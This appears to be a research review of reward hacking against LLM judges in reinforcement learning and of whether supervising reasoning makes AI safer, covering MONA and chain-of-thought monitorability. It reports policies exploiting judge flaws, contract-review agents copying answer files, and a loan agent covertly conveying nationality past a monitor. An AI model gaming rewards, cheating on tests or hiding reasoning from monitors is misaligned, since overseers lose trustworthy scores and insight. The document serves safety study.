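Blocking a single pattern did not prevent exploitation. In repeats of four runs, a rule rejected one pattern throughout training. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy first exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first. The policy switched to a different one, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 updates later. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy exploited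 first in three of the four runs.

The results also show that a judge can be more accurate on ordinary answers yet easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the policy's normal answers, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it was built from. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, and the other on 13 percent. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found less hacking with judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but such a measure can't reveal a flaw that ordinary answers never trigger.

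### Why hard questions matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets +0.54. A trick that fools the judge therefore has a much larger effect on a question that the policy usually fails.

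Rejected copies of a pattern count against it, so training reinforces the pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses in general. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 0.6 is therefore well above average on the hard problems but slightly below average on the easy ones, where an honest attempt is more likely to be accepted. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. If difficulty is the main one, a search agent that rarely finds the answer is especially likely to learn to exploit its judge's flaws.

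The same comparison explains why the first exploit may not last. If the claim about an advanced algorithm comes to fill most of the policy's responses, the average acceptance rate approaches 0.6. The claim about known theorems, accepted at a rate of 0.9, then becomes the better choice if the policy still produces it. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern began to spread rapidly between 10 and 130 updates after the first and eventually replaced it. The second pattern's initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5, lower than for any pattern that the policies exploited in the main runs. Exposure did not predict these replacements, although the pattern that took over always had the higher false-positive rate.

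It is less clear how well exposure works without planted patterns. In three control runs without them, no exploitation occurred in 300 updates. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed shows that a policy can find an empty opener that wasn't planted, but they didn't measure how often their model produced openers beforehand. The exposure experiments also used one small policy and patterns that earlier papers had already described.

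### Biases planted in a rubric judge

A lone "{" is obviously not an answer. The biases of a judge that scores open-ended responses are harder to isolate, because a good response can also be friendly or well organised. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem easier to study by adding a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

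reward = clean score + 0.5 × bias

The clean score comes from a judge with an ordinary rubric. A second judge sets the bias to 1 if the response contains a certain feature and to 0 otherwise. A response with a clean score of 0.4 that contains the feature gets a total of 0.9, beating a response with a clean score of 0.8 that lacks it. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the total kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The clean judge may also have biases, so its score is only an approximate gold measure.

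They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task: following detailed instructions, from a dataset called VerInstruct, and answering health questions from HealthBench. There were four biases:

- Lexical: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free".
- Tone: warm closing wishes.
- Self-praise: statements that the response meets the user's needs.
- Format: a fixed three-part structure.

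This gave eight combinations of task and bias, and the policy learned to exploit six of them. It didn't exploit the tone bias on instructions or the format bias on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to find in time. That would fit the exposure account, since every response with the feature gets the bonus and only the feature's rarity can keep the policy from learning to exploit it.

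To find when hacking began, they looked for the first update at which the bias had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (update) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
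| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 updates. For example, if 20 percent of good responses and 10 percent of bad ones contained a phrase, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio 2.25. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues explain that when a feature often appears in good responses, training for quality makes it more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on six runs, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a feature was to begin with.

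Once the policy found a bias, its speed in exploiting it seemed to depend on how easily it could produce the feature. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced lexical features 100 percent of the time, tone 99 percent, self-praise 95 percent and format 66 percent. Format was also the only bias that spread slowly after its onset. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely affected this, and the feature still took about 140 updates to spread from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring responses. However, only one format run led to hacking, so the explanation needs more tests.

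The biases that took longest to appear did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On HealthBench, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. In three of the six cases, including both self-praise runs, a run of 300 updates would have ended before the bias appeared.

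A test graded by another model can miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored higher (10.5) than the policy trained without a bias (8.5).

### Dating the onset from training logs

In a real run, no one can split the reward into a clean score and a bias. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that sees only the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each update, as a developer would. The agent can read samples, run Python code, and keep a list of hypotheses. In successful cases, it compared early and late responses, picked a suspicious feature, measured how common the feature was at several points in the run, and narrowed the search to where it began to spread.

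The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 updates on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where the onset was gradual. Depending on the thresholds, that onset could fall anywhere from update 301 to 443, a range that includes the agent's estimate of 383. A general coding agent using the same Qwen model was off by 33 updates on average. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced updates, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing this monitor the rewards did not help it detect the hacking in those runs.

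The detection agent costs about 5 cents per run, but its task was easier than catching hacking as it happens. It had the full log, including late responses where the feature was widespread, while a developer watching a live run would have only the early, ambiguous part. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

The agent sometimes identified about when the problem began but misdescribed it. In the health run with the tone bias, its estimate was only seven updates late, but it blamed comments about the response itself instead of warm closing wishes. A developer who used its description to write a negative rubric item, like those in DR Tulu, might penalise the wrong behaviour.

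### Instructions that reveal the exploit

It is also possible to look for exploits without training the policy at all. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept a model's weights fixed and changed only its system prompt, the general instructions it receives before each task. Their optimizer, GEPA, works in a loop:

1. A model, here Qwen3-30B, attempts a batch of tasks under the current prompt.
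2. A stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt to raise the reward.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the software tests it on other tasks and keeps it for further rounds.

Whatever strategy the optimizer finds has to be expressed in the prompt, where a developer can read it.

The researchers tried this on three tasks with a known flaw in the reward. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In the second, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. In the third, which is closest to a search agent and its judge, the model had to link words through common phrases and then list possible flaws in its answer. A judge read both parts, so the model could earn more by leaving the flaws out.

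For comparison, the same model was also trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Among the optimized prompts and trained models that often exploited the reward, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the models' written reasoning did. A model judge decided whether a text described the exploit, and such judges agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of labels. In most of the experiments, the optimizer was told to look for exploits because the models in that role seemed reluctant to suggest them. Another comparison suggests that the prompts are still more revealing than the written reasoning when the optimizer isn't given this instruction.

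A developer can then delete the unwanted instructions. Deleting them reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the intended task, although it lowered the flawed reward. However, the model doing the editing started with the exploit already identified, whereas a developer looking for unknown exploits would have to recognise them first.

The method suits a check before training because it needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, which took 20 to 160 times as many. But in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may find strategies that the optimizer misses. One remedy was to add responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning to the optimizer's input. This helps explain an exploit after training, but it can't be used beforehand because it requires the trained model.

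An optimized prompt can also leave out what the model already does. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticized its own answers under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't tell it to stop. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. For more complicated exploits, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as the reasoning.

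### Judges that fit their tuning set

Once developers know about a flaw, they usually adjust the judge's instructions and check its verdicts against some human labels. The adjusted judge may overfit those labels. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions for rating software code from 1 to 5. The judge matched the reference rating exactly in 80 percent of cases on the small subset used for tuning, but in only 51.9 percent on the full set of 54 code directories.

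The full set includes the tuning cases, so the judge's agreement on the remaining code must have been even lower, below 46 percent. The paper gives the size of the tuning subset as 15 in one place and 10 in another, but the bound holds for either.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. People rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the others. The judge may therefore have had to match a slightly different standard. The figures also come from single runs.

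On the full set, four successive rubric revisions, including stricter definitions and score caps for serious defects, left agreement between 42.6 and 46.3 percent, no better than the original 46.3. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to a final 51.9 percent, a gain of only five directories over the previous version.

In the same project, an optimizer exploited a judge's preference for certain words by rewriting a contract-review agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with them. The judge then approved 80.0 percent of the explanations, up from 23.1 percent, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

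### What an audit could check

No single check covers all of these failures. A developer could combine several, most of them before training and the last three during it:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give the judge empty and manipulative responses | Known flaws | Flaws that no one has listed |
| Calculate exposure | The likely first exploit | Later takeovers and rare patterns |
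| Optimize a prompt for the same reward | Exploits that a written instruction can trigger | Habits the model already has, and exploits that only training finds |
| Compare the judge with people on cases not used for tuning | A judge that fits its tuning set | Flaws that ordinary responses don't trigger |
| Search the logs for spreading features | Repeated phrases and templates | Gradual changes, and exploits that are still rare |
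| Have people label some recent high-scoring responses | False acceptances that the policy has learned to trigger | Rare errors, and errors that people overlook too |
| Include cases that no honest attempt can pass | Leaked answers and very lenient judges | Exploits that don't work on those cases |

Exposure is a weaker guide for long runs. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 sampled responses, its true rate is probably below 0.075 percent. Even if the judge always accepts the pattern, it would then reward at most 0.19 responses containing it per update, or 58 over 300 updates. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation began only after 234 to 804 such rewarded responses. But over 3,000 updates, the length of DR Tulu's training, the total could reach 576, which is within that range. For a run that long, a developer would need a larger sample or would have to repeat the measurement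 during training.

Citations need an extra step because there is no standard list of bad ones. A developer could collect unsupported citations from the untrained agent, sort them by type, and measure how often the judge accepts each type. One type might be citing a page that describes an event, such as the arrival of Tarnholm's railway, without giving the year claimed. If 5 percent of the agent's citations are of this type and the judge accepts 40 percent of them, the exposure is 5.1 wrongly accepted citations in every 256. This method would miss habits that develop only during training, as step inflation did in mathematics.

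In Wahi's project, a test case that was impossible by accident revealed that agents reviewing contracts were cheating. The agents had found files containing the expected answers and copied the answers, which gave them a perfect score on 47 cases. One of those cases mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Without access to the files, the agent scored 68.1 percent.

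A developer could ask a search agent about an invented town whose key page is missing from a closed search corpus. The agent can't recall the answer or find it by searching, so a high score for a supported answer would mean that the judge had accepted bad evidence or that the answer had leaked. This test would still miss an agent that cheats only when a relevant page exists.

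## Whether supervising reasoning makes AI systems safer

Some researchers favour scoring reasoning steps mainly for safety rather than accuracy. An outcome reward lets a model reach a result by any method, including methods its developers would reject if they understood them. Scoring the steps might keep the model to methods that people can understand. Critics reply that a judge can score only the reasoning the model writes down, and that training on those scores could make the written reasoning less trustworthy.

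### The case for supervising steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the case for supervising process in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay also published as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". They wrote it for Ought, a research organisation that studied how AI could help with literature reviews. The essay places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise a whole system for a measured result. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people understand and train each step separately, on its own demonstrations or feedback. A question-answering system, for example, might have one component that turns questions into search queries, another that picks out relevant extracts, and a third that condenses a long answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun place WebGPT between the two ends because it learned its query strategies from ratings of final answers.

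They give two reasons to prefer supervising the process over supervising outcomes. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, have no outcome that a developer could measure in time to train on. Second, a system that never trains on an outcome measure has no incentive to game one. They argue that a capable enough system trained on outcomes will eventually corrupt the measurement to raise its score, if that is easier than doing the work.

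Lightman and colleagues, who produced the PRM800K step labels, argued in 2023 that an outcome reward can reinforce a right answer that came from bad reasoning, whereas a step reward reinforces reasoning that people have endorsed. The search agents that skipped clues and still earned full reward show that the problem with outcome rewards is real. The benefit of step rewards is less certain, because Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among finished solutions. Their results don't show whether the reasoning stays sound once a policy is trained for approval.

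The point about gaming doesn't transfer easily to process reward models either, because a policy can also game step scores, as PURE's policy did when it earned reward for replying "Thank you". Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that training a system end to end will almost always do better on any single metric, and that the system's components gradually lose their separate meanings under it. Search-R1 is a clear example of end-to-end training, since one exact-match reward shapes its queries, reasoning and answers together.

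### MONA

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. For example, an agent might weaken a test early on and then pass it.

The method changes what counts toward the value of an action:

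ordinary reinforcement learning: value = reward for this action + rewards for all later actions

MONA: value = reward for this action + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Suppose a search agent turns the Tarnholm question into a checklist of facts to confirm, then does the research and earns a score for the share of them it confirmed.

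| Checklist | Approval of the checklist | Later score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Only the birthplace and the railway date | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the short checklist because a short checklist makes the later score easy to earn. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the short checklist's 0.6 with the 0.9 for the full, honest one, so it favours the full one. The overseer only has to avoid rating the short checklist above the full one, even if it doesn't realise that the short one is a trick.

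In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed synthetic loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality 100 percent of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality should have been right about 70 percent of the time at best.

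Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method, using the same rewards and the same monitor. The MONA agents reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and the ordinary agents exceeded it. Yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale for both. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents' rewrites were therefore passing on information that the monitor missed.

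An accident in the experiment suggests that the incentive to get the final decision right was enough to make the model convey nationality covertly, even without pressure from the monitor. In one version, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

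### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise it, but it doesn't always do the task worse. On a programming task where the agent wrote its own tests before the code, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept out of training.

Training with MONA can miss good strategies that are unfamiliar to the overseer. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. The researchers tested this trade-off more directly in a simple grid world by varying how many steps ahead the agent optimised. A longer horizon made the reward hack more likely, but when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon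 to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. For today's systems, they recommend more monitoring instead.

MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a poor action sound sensible. Steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to assess. A search agent's tool calls are convenient steps, but its final report is a single step that may contain dozens of claims, and MONA would not protect against unsupported citations in it.

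Most of the step rewards that developers use for search agents don't meet MONA's conditions. One condition is that approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the agent learned to steer the frozen model and the hack returned. Math-Shepherd and TreePS-RAG score steps in much the same way, by the success of sampled continuations. GRPO's version for process rewards breaks the other condition, because each step's advantage includes the scores of all later steps. RAG-Gym comes closer, because GPT-4o ranked the proposed queries before the search engine ran them, but it kept only trajectories that ended in a correct answer. These methods may give more precise feedback than an outcome reward, but MONA's safety argument doesn't apply to them.

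### What a judge of reasoning can't see

Many models write out private reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this an opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also call the opportunity fragile and recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

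When a judge grades a model's written reasoning, the model can earn reward by changing the text without changing whatever produces the answer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative about misbehaviour. The developer then still has a misbehaving model and has lost one way of detecting the misbehaviour. Similarly, after a model is trained on a gold measure, a high score on that measure is no longer independent evidence. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria.

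How much of its reasoning a model can leave unwritten probably depends on the task. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes a model's tendency to write down its chain of thought (CoT) from its need to do so. If a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. Redwood guesses that training against reasoning mostly changes the tendency, so the reasoning would stay most readable on the hardest tasks.

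That protection may be shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, because better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from pre-deployment tests at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

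Training on private reasoning may not always do harm. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward without a judge. It favours reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If an agent answers "1874" half the time and "1847" half the time, the initial uncertainty about its answer is one bit, and reasoning that always reveals which answer will follow removes all of it. The researchers tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. On models without this degradation, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

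This is a useful counterexample to the idea that any reward on reasoning must make it less informative. But mutual information only measures how well the reasoning predicts the answer. Reasoning that contained only "1874" would also remove the whole bit of uncertainty, but it would not show whether the agent had found the year on a page or remembered it.

### Private reasoning, written solutions and actions

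Arguments about "supervising reasoning" often run together three different things that a judge might score.

| What the judge scores | In the Tarnholm example | What the judge can check it against | Main risk of rewarding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | "I think it was 1874, but I need a page for that" | The rest of the trajectory | The text reveals less about what drives the answer |
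| A solution written for a reader | The explanation that accompanies "1874" | Logic and sources | A persuasive but wrong explanation |
| Actions | The railway query and the link to the local-history page | Search results and the cited page | Searches and citations made for show |

The argument from endorsed reasoning is strongest for written solutions, such as the proofs graded by DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier. A reader needs a proof to be valid as written, and it remains valid even if the model found it in some other way. A judge can still be wrong about a solution, but there is much less difference between making the text look right and making it right when the text is the product.

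MONA matters most for actions, because they change what the agent encounters later. It also matters for text that a later step depends on, such as the rewritten loan application. The concern that an agent's writing may be uninformative applies less to its actions, because a query returns the same results whatever the agent wrote about it. A judge can still reward actions that don't affect the answer, and only a test that alters the evidence can show whether the answer depended on that evidence.

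The case against grading is strongest for private reasoning, which several methods for search and coding agents grade. VERITAS and CW-GRPO score the reasoning between tool calls, and *ReCode* scores the reasoning that precedes a program. Their accuracy gains don't show whether the reasoning would still reveal misbehaviour. The rubric in *Chaining the Evidence* and the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem because their judges don't see the private reasoning.

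Leaving private reasoning out of the reward reduces the training pressure on that reasoning but doesn't remove it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that training on outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them. Redwood suspects that this effect has influenced Anthropic's models more than any direct grading has, because the models don't sharply separate their thinking from their output and sometimes think in the output.

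### Laboratory policies and lapses

OpenAI presents the monitoring of private reasoning as one of several layers of safety in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported cases where private reasoning reached the systems that set rewards, and both now treat such cases as errors. Redwood's two reviews describe these incidents:

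| Model | Share of training affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first incident | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | Technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | Graders had access to the reasoning |

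The two companies depended on readable reasoning to different degrees. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on it, so keeping reasoning readable was not a top priority for Anthropic.

OpenAI found its lapse after building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training. It then checked for damage and found that graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

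Redwood Research's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the lapse would otherwise have raised. Averages can miss a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while every average stayed the same. This would involve 15 in every million trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times higher), but training runs at this scale are so large that even this fraction could exceed the training in most published experiments. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the lapse had suppressed this kind of evidence. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to cause harm.

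Simple checks could have caught the larger lapses. Private reasoning appeared in 8 percent of reward inputs, so a random sample of 100 would have had a 99.98 percent chance of including at least one such input. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, a sample of that size would have had a chance below 1 percent of including an affected input. Redwood Research suggests a test that works at larger scale, in which a developer changes only the private reasoning in a trajectory and checks whether the reward changes by more than its normal random variation.
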